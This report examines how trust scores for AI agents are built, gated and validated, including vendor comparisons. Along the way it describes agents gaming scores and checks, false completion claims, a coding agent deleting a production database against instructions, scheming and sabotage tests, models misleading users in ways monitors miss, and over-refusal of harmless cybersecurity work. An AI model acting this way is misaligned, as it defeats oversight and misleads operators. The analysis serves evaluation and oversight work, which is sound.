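| Policy | Abrupt drop | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
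|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| Never changes the level | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |

When readiness declined gradually, TRAP was about as protective as a policy that never changes anything. It lowered the agent's level on 4 of the 100 traces when the decline took 5 intervals, and on none when it took longer. The figure for 20 intervals is smaller only because readiness takes longer to drop below the level the agent holds when it falls more slowly.

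Shihab and colleagues used artificial signals rather than real agents, and they measured excess authority against the same readiness score that TRAP uses, so the figures aren't evidence about actual harm. But the failure on slow declines follows from the first rule, which is TRAP's only way to lower an agent's level, so it doesn't depend on those details.

This rule misses slow drift. The invoice agent opens the contract half a percentage point less often each week but never has a sharp fall, so TRAP would leave its authority unchanged for all 40 weeks. A rolling baseline misses this drift for the same reason.

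Shihab and colleagues suggest combining an immediate response to sharp drops with a second trigger based on the score's level, but they haven't tested the combination. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for personal agents, which demotes an agent after either a verified incident or a sustained drop in its reputation.

A trigger based on the level can still miss a large drop in one dimension if it applies only to a composite score. AWS demotes an agent when its total falls to the bottom of its tier. If the invoice agent's checks made up a dimension with a weight of 20%, their fall from 90% to 70% would lower the total by only 4 points, so an agent that started at 96 would end at 92 and keep full autonomy. A fixed floor of 80% on the checks would demote it around week 20.

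### Scores against hard gates

AWS's safety floor is an example of a hard gate, a condition that blocks an action whatever the other values are. A plain weighted score is compensatory, meaning that a good value on one dimension can offset a bad one on another. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) argues that a score should never authorise a high-risk action. Under this proposal, a required check blocks the action if it fails or if its result is unknown.

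Zabolotnii compared the two kinds of rule on coding agents that wanted to write to files. Three detectors looked for writes outside the permitted area, secrets in the code and tampering with tests. The gate rule refused an action if any detector fired. The score rule refused it if

$$\sum_i w_i m_i \geq \tau,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if detector $i$ fired and 0 if it didn't, $w_i$ is its weight and $\tau$ is the threshold. The weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the threshold of 0.6 came from an introductory example in a vendor's documentation. (Another guide from the same vendor sets a separate threshold for each hazard.)

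The test had 174 constructed cases. The right decision was to block the action in 63 of them and to ask a person in 24, and the other 87 were harmless. The score rule admitted 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked and all 24 it should have referred to a person, because no single detector's weight reaches the 0.6 needed to stop an action. The seven cases it blocked had set off two detectors, with a total weight of 0.70.

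The gate rule admitted none of the 63, but it admitted seven of the 24 cases that needed a person until Zabolotnii improved the detectors and retested them on the same cases. It also blocked two harmless actions, which the score rule allowed.

A theorem in the paper gives the exact condition under which the rules agree. Suppose all weights and the threshold are positive, each detector gives only a yes or a no, and each one fires alone in at least one case. The two rules then make the same decision in every case if and only if

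$$\tau \leq \min_i w_i.$$

If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any detector that fires causes a refusal, as under the gate rule. If the threshold is higher than some detector's weight, the score rule admits a case in which only that detector fires, while the gate rule refuses it. The score therefore matches the gates only when nothing can compensate for a failed check.

The same reasoning applies to a trust score from 0 to 1000 if each dimension either passes or fails. An agent that fails only the dimension with the smallest weight still scores $1000(1-w_{\min})$, so the threshold has to be higher than that. The smallest weight in Microsoft's tutorial is 0.15, so the threshold would have to be above 850. A threshold of 700 would admit an agent that had completely failed the security dimension.

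Real trust scores are harder to fix in this way because their dimensions are averages rather than single results. In the toolkit, an agent with a perfect score loses only 25 points for its first breach, so even a threshold of 900 wouldn't stop it. The theorem doesn't cover continuous values like these averages.

The study also provides good evidence that the vendor's example failed because of its settings rather than because it used a score. When Zabolotnii chose new weights and a threshold of 0.05 with hindsight, the score rule made the same decision as the gates in every case, including the two mistaken refusals. Someone who wants to keep a score can choose better settings, although the score then works as a set of gates.

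Both rules also depend on the same detectors. OpenAI's Codex, running a model from a different company than the model that helped build the first test, wrote another 124 cases without seeing the gates or the earlier cases. Of these, 79 contained a fault. The gates and the retuned score each admitted 35 of the 79, while the vendor's settings admitted 78. Some of the 35 were placeholder passwords that the detector is designed to ignore, or faults it was not designed to find. After adjusting for these, the gates admitted 16 of 62, or 26%.

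Better detectors are therefore likely to help a company that already blocks on any single failed check more than another change to the decision rule would. The zero out of 63 is weak evidence of how the gates would perform elsewhere, because Zabolotnii wrote both the gates and the first set of cases, and the gates' code isn't public. The 26% is more informative, though it still comes from constructed cases.

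Gates also need up-to-date information. Gates that looked only at the current state made the right decision in 12 of 18 test sequences of events. They didn't track, for instance, whether a person had approved the current version of an action or an earlier one. The full version of the gate, which tracked this, was right in all 18, but Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected answers.

### Where a score still helps

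The best argument for keeping a score is that it can help reviewers decide where to look. Gates can't do this, and they can add to the workload. If they sent 0.1% of the fleet's two million daily steps to reviewers, that would be 2,000 cases a day, or about 167 hours of work at five minutes each.

Suppose the company's ten reviewers can check 1,000 traces a day, and that 50 of the 500 agents make mistakes in 5% of tasks while the rest do so in 0.5%. Checking traces at random would find about 9.5 mistakes a day. If the score correctly picked out the 50 agents and the reviewers spent half their time on those agents, they would find about 27.5. An uninformative score would do about as well as random checks. A bad score is therefore much less dangerous when used to direct reviewers than when used to authorise payments, provided the reviewers keep checking some traces from every agent.

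The company should then compare agents by mistakes per trace reviewed. If it used total mistakes instead, the agents it reviewed most would score worse because reviewers would find more of their mistakes, and the lower scores would lead to even more reviews.

A score can also reveal a pattern that gates miss. If each of five dimensions has a floor of 70, an agent with 75 on all of them passes every gate. But its total of 750 would stand out in a fleet where most agents score about 950, which would be a good reason to review its work before anything fails. NIST makes the related point that scores that account for recent history can adapt to changes faster than rules that administrators update by hand.

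It is also reasonable to use a score to grant low-risk permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for how agents hand over work, allows routine permissions for agents with a reputation score above a threshold when the task is not critical and is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work such as healthcare, it calls for permissions that adapt to the risk.

A company can also use a summary to take permissions away but not to grant them. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, an identity management product, combines signs such as unusual access and spikes in sign-ins into a high, medium or low risk level for each agent. A standard policy blocks agents at high risk. Zabolotnii's principles allow this too, since low confidence may reduce an agent's autonomy but high confidence doesn't excuse it from a required check.

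Staff might check one in 100 refunds from an agent that scores 980 and one in five from an agent that scores 600. A person would still have to approve every £40,000 refund from either agent.

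## How a trust score can be validated

A company that ties permissions to a trust score assumes that agents with higher scores will cause fewer problems. Validating the score means checking that assumption. Lenders have done this with credit scores for decades, and companies that sell agent scores compare their products to credit scores. Zypero Intellect, for example, markets its AegentScore as working "like a FICO score". The product's listing in an IBM directory includes no validation data, and IBM notes that it doesn't verify what companies write there.

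### What lenders check

To build a credit score, a lender takes what it knew about each past borrower on one date and looks at what happened over a fixed period afterwards, often one or two years. It decides beforehand what counts as a bad outcome, such as falling 90 days behind on payments. It uses these outcomes to set how many points each fact about a borrower is worth, and tests the score on borrowers it had set aside.

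Lenders test how well a credit score ranks people using the AUC, which here is the chance that a good borrower outscores a bad one. They often convert it to the Gini coefficient, $2 \times \mathrm{AUC} - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Lenders also tie points to odds. Suppose 600 points stand for 30 good borrowers to every bad one, and every 20 points double the odds:

$$\text{score} = 600 + 20\log_2\frac{\text{odds}}{30}.$$

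A score of 660 then means 240 good borrowers to every bad one. If a good loan earns £300 and a bad one loses £6,000, the lender breaks even at odds of 20 to 1, so its threshold is the score for those odds, 588 points.

A score of 700 in Microsoft's toolkit doesn't correspond to any particular odds of failure, so nobody can use it to estimate how many bad refunds to expect. AegentScore lets customers choose their own weights, so even if one customer worked out the odds for a given score, they might not apply to another customer.

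An agent score should pass five tests.

| Test | What the company does | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Scores unchanged agents again | Share of variance due to real differences |
| Changed weights | Recalculates with other reasonable weights | Share of agents that change tier or order |
| Independent judgement | Asks people to rate agents without seeing the score | Kappa |
| Prediction | Records the scores, then counts later incidents | AUC, and predicted against actual incidents |
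| Usefulness | Compares decisions made with and without the score | Total cost of reviews and mistakes |

### Repeated runs

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on five models on 50 tasks from a benchmark of professional work. They ran each task five times under the same settings and rated each result as pass, partial or fail. The share of tasks whose rating varied between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

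The 46% figure is also hard to reproduce. Sediqin and colleagues drew the 50 tasks from a set of 87. In separate runs of all 87 with the same model and settings, only 25.3% changed band. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 would have changed band, but 23 did.

They measured repeatability with

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between runs of the same task. For the 87 tasks these were 0.143 and 0.040, so $\rho$ was 0.78. The other 22% of the variation came from which run happened to be saved.

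An agent's trust score should be steadier than this because it averages many tasks. With the same variance between runs, an average over 50 tasks would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.040/50} = 0.028$, or 28 points on a scale of 1000. How much this matters depends on how widely the agents' true scores vary. If their standard deviation is 60 points, $\rho$ is 0.82. If it is 20 points, $\rho$ is 0.33, and most of the variation in measured scores is noise. A score can therefore distinguish a terrible agent from a decent one well but be nearly useless for ranking the decent ones.

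### Changed weights

The designers of agent scores mostly choose the weights themselves, whereas lenders estimate theirs from outcomes. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) examined how much the choice of weights matters in SkillFortify, a tool that scores "skills" (third-party extensions that give agents new abilities). SkillFortify gives weights of 0.3 each to the skill's publisher and the findings of a code analysis, and 0.2 each to the skill's popularity and its record of past vulnerabilities.

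Bhardwaj recalculated the scores of ten constructed skills with 100 random sets of weights. On average, a skill's score had a standard deviation of 13% of its mean. The paper is inconsistent about the range, giving 7% to 17% for the ten skills but at least 25% for skills with mixed signals.

Even a variation of 13% can change a skill's trust level if its score is near a threshold. A skill with an average score of 0.70 would have a standard deviation of 0.09. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about three in ten sets of weights would put it above 0.75, in SkillFortify's top level.

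It is more useful to know how often agents change rank when the weights change. Suppose the invoice agent scores 95 each for policy compliance and security, 70 for quality, and 60 each for resources and collaboration. The refund agent scores 75 each for policy compliance and security, 85 for quality, and 90 each for resources and collaboration. With the weights in Microsoft's tutorial, the invoice agent's total is 795 and the refund agent's is 815. Weights of 0.35 each for policy compliance and security and 0.10 each for the other three would reverse the ranking, giving the invoice agent 855 and the refund agent 790. Both sets of weights are defensible, and only evidence about which agent causes more trouble can show which set is better.

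SkillFortify also halves a skill's trust score about every 69 days if nobody updates the skill. In Bhardwaj's simulation, an abandoned skill's score fell from 0.85 to 0.35 after 90 days and 0.14 after 180. These figures come from the decay formula, so they don't show that abandoned skills become dangerous at that rate. To test that, someone would have to compare vulnerabilities in skills that had gone 90 days without an update with those in recently updated skills.

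### Independent judgement

People who know the work can rate a sample of agents, and the company can compare their ratings with the agents' tiers. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two ratings agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all cases are alike. Sediqin and colleagues had two people judge the seriousness of 40 false claims by GPT-5.6 Sol that it had completed a task. They agreed on 36, but almost all the claims were serious, so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement and kappa was only 0.29. A company that rates most of its agents "trusted" would have the same problem if it used a random sample. It should pick agents from every tier and report the percentage agreement alongside kappa.

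When people's ratings are used to validate a trust score, the raters shouldn't know the score. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of how 15 people's trust in AI systems changed during use, participants could see cues about the system's trustworthiness throughout, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the cues on their ratings from the effect of the system's behaviour.

A more serious mistake is circular validation, in which the label the score should predict comes from the score's own inputs. Suppose the company calls an agent untrustworthy if the permission system often denies its actions, but denials also lower policy compliance, one of the score's dimensions. Even if the five dimensions in Microsoft's tutorial were unrelated and varied equally, the total would have a correlation of 0.55 with policy compliance because it includes policy compliance. The score would look like a fair predictor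 without predicting anything. The Agent Stability Index simulation had this flaw in its results on human interventions.

Quadri reports that in a 24-hour simulation of attacks on 40 agents, KYA's misbehaviour signals clustered at the times of the attacks. This is a reasonable test of whether the detectors work, but it can't validate a score built from those signals, because the attacks were meant to trigger them.

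Circular validation is harder to notice when a model does the grading. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) adjusts an agent's stated confidence to match scores from a language model judge, because correct answers are often unavailable or don't capture the quality of the reasoning. If the judge scores fluent mistakes too highly, the adjusted confidence will also be too high for those mistakes. Comparing the adjusted confidence with the same judge's scores would not reveal the error.

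A simple way around this is to plant a known fault in an agent and check whether its score drops. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) used a similar approach for a questionnaire about people's trust in AI. Its hypothesis was that ratings would be higher in a trustworthy condition than in an untrustworthy one. The company could give a copy of the refund agent last year's returns policy and run both versions on the same requests in a sandbox. If the company calculated the scores with the sample code in Microsoft's tutorial, the faulty copy would probably score as well as the original, because an invalid refund runs without an error.

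### Prediction of later incidents

To test whether trust scores predict incidents, the company could record every agent's score on 1 March, keep those records unchanged, and count incidents per task over the next 90 days. It would then check discrimination (whether low-scoring agents had more incidents per task) and calibration (whether each score band had as many as expected).

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a score can be well calibrated but bad at distinguishing successes from failures. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same for successes and failures, so the AUC is 0.5.

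*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination for 15 models, using the confidence that agents stated after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The labels also have to be right. Of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, 24 contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration was better on these than on the full set, where errors in the answer key had made agents look overconfident when they were confident and correct.

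A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bands by predicted probability and calculates

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in band $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar{y}_b$ is the actual success rate and $\bar{c}_b$ is the average prediction.

A trust score can be calibrated quite well if correct answers are known. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scores an answer by the share of its checked claims that pass. On 484 held-out answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.111, mainly because the score was overconfident. Converting the scores to probabilities with a fitted curve reduced the error to 0.060.

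About 19% of those answers, or 92, were wrong. If an agent caused one incident in 10,000 tasks, it would take 920,000 tasks to collect as many failures. The ECE is nearly useless at that rate, because a score that always predicted zero incidents would have an ECE of 0.0001. Comparing counts is better. If a tier was predicted to have 10 incidents in 100,000 tasks and had 30, its predicted rate was too low by a factor of three.

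### Usefulness for decisions

A score can predict incidents without improving any decision. If a review costs $c$, a mistake costs $L$ and reviewers catch every mistake, an agent should act alone only when its chance of a mistake is below $c/L$. At £2 per review, the limit is 5% for a £40 refund and 1 in 20,000 for a £40,000 refund.

Suppose the company handles 1,000 refunds of £40 each. Half come from agents that are wrong 1% of the time and half from agents that are wrong 10% of the time, and the score separates the two groups perfectly.

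| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | £0 | £2,200 | £2,200 |
| Review everything | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Review a random half | £1,000 | £1,100 | £2,100 |
| Review the half with lower scores | £1,000 | £200 | £1,200 |

The score saves £800 compared with the best policy that doesn't use it. For refunds of £40,000, both groups' rates are far above 1 in 20,000, so the company should review everything. The score then saves nothing, although it predicts as well as before.

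This calculation needs probabilities, not just a ranking. A company that knows only that one agent scores 720 and another 680 can't tell whether either agent's probability is below 5%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes the same point about security alerts, where thresholds based on uncalibrated scores may not match the real risk.

### Why agents yield fewer outcomes than borrowers

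Most agent incidents are harder to recognise than a missed loan payment, and the total number of agent runs is usually unknown, whereas a lender knows how many loans it made. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. In one, a headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. Agreement between labellers ranged from a kappa of 0.65 on what the agent had decided to 0.88 on whether an attacker was involved, and a language model settled disagreements on 134 incidents.

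Even a perfectly labelled collection of incidents isn't enough to calculate how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks similar agents completed without trouble. Pan and colleagues recommend registries that publish how many systems are in use and how many hours they have run or tool calls they have made. Validating a trust score would also require each agent's score from before its incident and the scores of comparable agents that had no incidents.

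A single company has the denominators it needs to calculate rates for its own agents, but the permissions it gives them distort the outcomes it observes. Lenders have a similar problem because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Some estimate the missing outcomes, which is called reject inference, and some approve a small random sample of applicants they would normally reject.

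For agents, the distortion can reverse the apparent ranking. Suppose low-scoring agents make a serious mistake in 1 in 1,000 tasks and high-scoring agents in 1 in 10,000, so the score separates the two groups well. The company has a person approve everything the low-scoring agents do, and these reviewers catch 95% of the mistakes. Only 1 in 20,000 of the low-scoring agents' tasks now ends in an incident, half the rate of the high-scoring agents, so someone who looked only at incidents would conclude that the score was backwards.

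The company can largely avoid this by counting mistakes that reviewers stopped as well as those that caused harm. It has this advantage over lenders because a blocked agent can still propose an action that someone can judge. The same reviewers should also judge a random sample of actions from high-scoring agents, without knowing which actions came from which group.

In 8 of the 21 cases in *CRiDiT*, the people running the study stepped in to repair the system within two steps of a fall in a participant's trust. This makes it hard to tell whether trust recovered because of the repair or because it tends to recover after a low point. A company that retrains every agent whose score drops will find it just as hard to tell whether the retraining helped.

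### How many runs it takes

Suppose the company wants to claim that agents in its top tier cause an incident in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without an incident would be $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% when $p$ is 1 in 10,000, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The company needs 29,956 runs, or about 30,000, all without an incident. A single incident raises the requirement to about 47,400.

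| Rate to rule out | Runs with no incident | Runs with one incident | Days for one agent with no incident, at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 150 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 94,900 | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,400 | 1,500 |

An agent that does five tasks a day would take more than 16 years to produce enough evidence for a rate below 1 in 10,000. Small tests leave much more uncertainty. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but Bhardwaj notes that the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%.

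Good agents often fail the test too. If the top tier's true incident rate were 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without an incident. For an 80% chance, the rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

Pooling the agents in a tier makes the required number of runs manageable. A tier of 150 agents that each do 200 tasks a day reaches 30,000 runs in one day. However, the result applies to the tier as a whole and not to each agent. If one agent caused one incident per 150 tasks and the other 149 agents caused none, the tier's rate would be 1 in 22,500, well within the limit, even though that one agent caused more than one incident a day.

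Incidents also tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and Pony AI's about three times as much. After allowing for this, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement at Waymo from chance. If agents' incidents cluster to a similar degree, the company might need 60,000 to 90,000 runs instead of 30,000. Runs from a single day are especially weak evidence, because they all share that day's model version, tools and mix of customers. The company also has to restart the count when it switches to a new model.

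The calculation assumes that the company notices every incident. If it notices only half, it needs twice as many runs. Noticing incidents is probably the tightest constraint. Suppose the top tier's incident rate is 1 in 10,000 and the next tier's is 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of confirming the difference, the company would need about 230,000 runs in each tier. Its agents complete that many in five days, but its ten reviewers, who can read 1,000 traces a day between them, would need about 15 months if they had to read every trace to find the incidents. The company would do better to start with incidents that a program can recognise, such as duplicate payments.

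### What has been tested against real incidents

No published study seems to have recorded agents' trust scores and then checked them against later incidents in real use. Quadri, who designed KYA, describes its weights as heuristic and not calibrated against incident data, and Nag and colleagues write that the weights in their system, AgentAudit, "remain to be calibrated empirically".

The closest attempt at validation is Quadri's reconstruction of a well-known failure in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Quadri rebuilt the agent's configuration from public accounts and got a risk score of 91 out of 100, rated "critical". Under KYA's default rules, the agent's first attempt to write data would then have gone to a person for approval. Quadri calls this "one data point, not a calibration study" and doesn't claim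 that KYA would have prevented the deletion.

A single incident can't measure discrimination, which is how well a score separates agents that cause incidents from those that don't, without a comparison. If most coding agents with database access also score above 85 and never delete anything, a score of 91 does little to identify the ones that will. Of the five other example agents that Quadri uses to test KYA's multipliers, two are also rated critical. A more informative test would be to score 100 agents that caused incidents and 100 similar ones that didn't, without telling the scorers which were which.

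Rabanser and colleagues provide better evidence about measurement, though not about incidents. They average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, and leave safety out because an average could hide a 1% chance of catastrophe. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved much less than accuracy did. But they tested agents on two benchmarks, so their results don't show whether agents with higher reliability scores cause less harm in actual use. They also describe their choice of measures and how they combine them as subjective.

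### Gaming the score

A score that predicts incidents today may stop doing so once people try to raise it, even if no one cheats. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of an agent's prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score has a standard deviation of 28 points, the winner will score about 52 points above its true level on average. Sediqin and colleagues saw a similar effect in tasks that had a recorded pass but whose repeated runs fell in different bands. For all five models, the repeats scored lower on average than the recorded run. A team that picks a version this way should score it again on new tasks and use only the second result.

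Gaming a trust score can take little effort. Under the rules in Microsoft's tutorial, a team could win back about 90% of the points lost to a breach by having the agent open a harmless file 22 times. In SkillFortify, high marks elsewhere can make up for a poor code analysis. It labels a skill "formally verified" if its total reaches 0.75, so a skill with no dependencies and full marks for publisher, popularity and history qualifies even if the analysis of its code gives it only 0.17 out of 1. Bhardwaj proves that positive evidence never lowers a skill's score and argues that this rewards improvement, but the same property also rewards fake reviews.

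Agents can also earn credit without doing the work. Sediqin and colleagues traced where the values in each answer came from, and flagged answers that had no computation behind them or used values copied from the material the agent was given. They flagged 1 of the 22 results that the benchmark had recorded as passes for Claude Opus 5, and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't infer that the agents intended to cheat. Only 19 of all 84 recorded passes (22.6%) held up when they also required the benchmark's grader to reproduce the result, the agent to make no serious false claim, and repeated runs to stay in one band. On a second benchmark, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) held up. A trust score that counted every recorded pass as a success would include many doubtful ones.

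Their check can also be gamed. When they inserted correct answers that the agent hadn't worked out, the check flagged 36 of 38. It flagged only 2 of 45 when a program run by the agent wrote the inserted value, because the value then looked computed. An agent trained to pass this check could learn to print its guesses from a script.

Some scoring rules reward an agent for stating its confidence honestly. Under AWS's double penalty for confident failures, an agent could protect its score by never claiming confidence. The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use for predictability, removes this incentive. It penalises a stated confidence $c$ by $(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with an 80% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.16 if it states 80%, 0.20 if it states 100% and 0.25 if it states 50%. The expected penalty is lowest when the agent states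 its true chance of success, although it could still improve its average by taking only easy tasks.

The company's best protection is a measure that doesn't affect any agent's score. Each week, reviewers could check a random sample of tasks, chosen without regard to trust scores, and record the share with mistakes. If the fleet's average score rose by 60 points over a quarter while that share stayed the same, the company would know not to loosen any permissions.

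## Why equal scores can mean different things for different vendors' models

Suppose a refund agent on vendor A's model and another on vendor B's both score 800 out of 1000. A company that gives them the same permissions assumes they are equally trustworthy. That assumption can be wrong even if the score predicts incidents well among each vendor's agents, because the same behaviour may earn different scores on different models.

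### When scores are comparable

The company needs a property that psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same ability tend to get the same scores, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check for it when, for instance, they suspect that a test is biased against non-native speakers. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the idea to tests of bias in language models, where scores in two languages are comparable only if both versions of the test measure the same thing.

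For a trust score, let $T$ be the score, $\theta$ the agent's true behaviour (such as how often it makes harmful mistakes on a given mix of work) and $v$ the vendor. Measurement invariance requires that

$$P(T \mid \theta, v) = P(T \mid \theta).$$

Equal scores mean the same thing across vendors when, if the company already knew how an agent behaves, learning the vendor's name would not help it guess the score. Suppose instead that agents that make harmful mistakes in 1% of tasks average 800 on vendor A's model and 760 on vendor B's. An agent that scores 800 on B's model then probably makes harmful mistakes less often than one that scores 800 on A's.

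A gap between the vendors' average scores may mean that B's agents really behave worse, so it doesn't prove that the measurement is unfair. To test for invariance, the company needs agents from both vendors that it knows from other evidence to behave equally well. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for humans, concludes that nobody can assume invariance between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

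### Refusals and denied calls

Suppose one in ten requests to each refund agent asks for something company policy forbids. The agent on A's model tells the customer it can't help and calls no tool. The agent on B's model calls the refund tool, and the permission system denies the call. No money leaves the company in either case, so the two agents do equal harm.

Under the rules in Microsoft's tutorial, a denied call is a bad signal for policy compliance, while a refusal in text sends no signal. If denials make up 10% of the second agent's policy signals, its policy compliance settles around 90 instead of 100. With a weight of 0.25, this costs it

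$$1000 \times 0.25 \times 0.10 = 25 \text{ points}.$$

If both agents still score 800, the agent on B's model must have gained the 25 points in other parts of the score. For example, output quality has a weight of 0.20, so customers or reviewers might have accepted its work 12.5 percentage points more often.

The penalty for attempting forbidden refunds is arguably reasonable, because those attempts will succeed if the permission system ever has a gap. But the policy compliance score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a forbidden refund from one that was never asked for it, and it doesn't penalise an agent that also refuses valid refunds.

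The gap also depends on what the company records. If the company counts every refusal as a failed task, the agent on A's model loses 20 points for output quality. If the other agent responds to each denial by offering an exchange, and the company counts this as a success, that agent loses only the original 25 points. The gap shrinks to 5 points, although neither agent has changed.

### The joint evaluation of 2025

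Vendors' models differ in how readily they decline. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported half of the results, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported the other half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Both reports covered Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which the companies accessed through APIs with some external safeguards relaxed.

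In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered far more often and made more mistakes. On one set of short questions, OpenAI's o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

Suppose two models are each right on half the questions they answer. Out of 100 questions, the first declines 70 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the second answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The first model ranks higher if the score counts mistakes, but lower if it counts correct answers.

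A company couldn't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points for each vendor, because the Claude models were more likely to decline one kind of request and o3 another. In Anthropic's tests, which put models in extreme situations, o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Many of these requests involved ordinary cybersecurity work.

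Models can also get similar totals by failing on different things. OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor and not reveal answers, then tried to persuade them to reveal the answers anyway. Sonnet 4 tended to resist appeals to outside authority or sympathy, such as a student with an urgent deadline, but gave in when someone claimed that the tutoring rules had changed. o3 showed roughly the reverse pattern. Which model scores higher therefore depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the test contains.

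Many tests also favour one vendor because of how they were built. OpenAI's tests for scheming (secretly breaking rules, or lying about having done so) put models in 13 simulated situations, 100 times each. The designers had developed almost all of these situations to catch scheming by OpenAI's own smaller reasoning models. That should have made OpenAI's models look worse, but the two vendors' models scored almost the same. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the way the tests were built didn't matter or OpenAI's models were somewhat better than their scores suggest.

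Anthropic's half had the opposite problem, because its software suited Claude. A version of Claude Opus 4 played the users and invented the situations, and a Claude judge scored roughly 1,250 conversations. The OpenAI models had to write tool calls as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations, often by claiming to use a tool, then ending their turn without calling it.

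In a test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to tool software that discarded the models' private reasoning between turns. They don't think tool errors substantially changed the results on flattery or misuse, which mostly depended on text.

Neither company claims to have made a precise comparison. Bowman and colleagues write that, for the judge's scores, "absolute values are not meaningful", because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, but they think clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour. Each company also reported good results for the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 often did as well as its own best models or better, and OpenAI found that the Claude models were best at following system instructions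 when users tried to override them.

Even so, two methods used by the same team can give different results. In Anthropic's main audit, o3 did better than the Claude 4 models in many respects, but it didn't in a separate audit where a Claude agent chose its own lines of attack. A company that saw only one of these audits could reach a different conclusion about which vendor to trust, depending on which one it saw.

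### What providers expose

A trust score can use only what the company can observe, and this varies by provider. Some monitors read a model's reasoning to find plans to deceive. Bowman and colleagues had to leave out such evaluations because they couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

The comparison can be unfair even when a monitor can read both models' reasoning. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even as it misled the user. A monitor that looks for stated plans to lie would therefore catch o3 more often for the same conduct, and so give a lower score to the model that is easier to supervise. OpenAI read examples but didn't count them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

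Token counts aren't equivalent between vendors because their models have different tokenizers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that providers also count tokens differently. Suppose both refund agents have a budget of 10,000 tokens and write the same text, which one provider counts as 10,000 tokens and the other as 12,500. The second agent gets 0.8 for tokens and, if it finishes on time, 1 for time, so its resource efficiency is 90 instead of 100. If resource efficiency has a weight of 0.15, the agent loses 15 points for using a different tokenizer.

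Many providers don't return log-probabilities, so measures based on them can't be computed for every model. If the company estimates confidence from log-probabilities for one vendor's model and from the agent's own statements for another's, the two confidence scores may measure different things.

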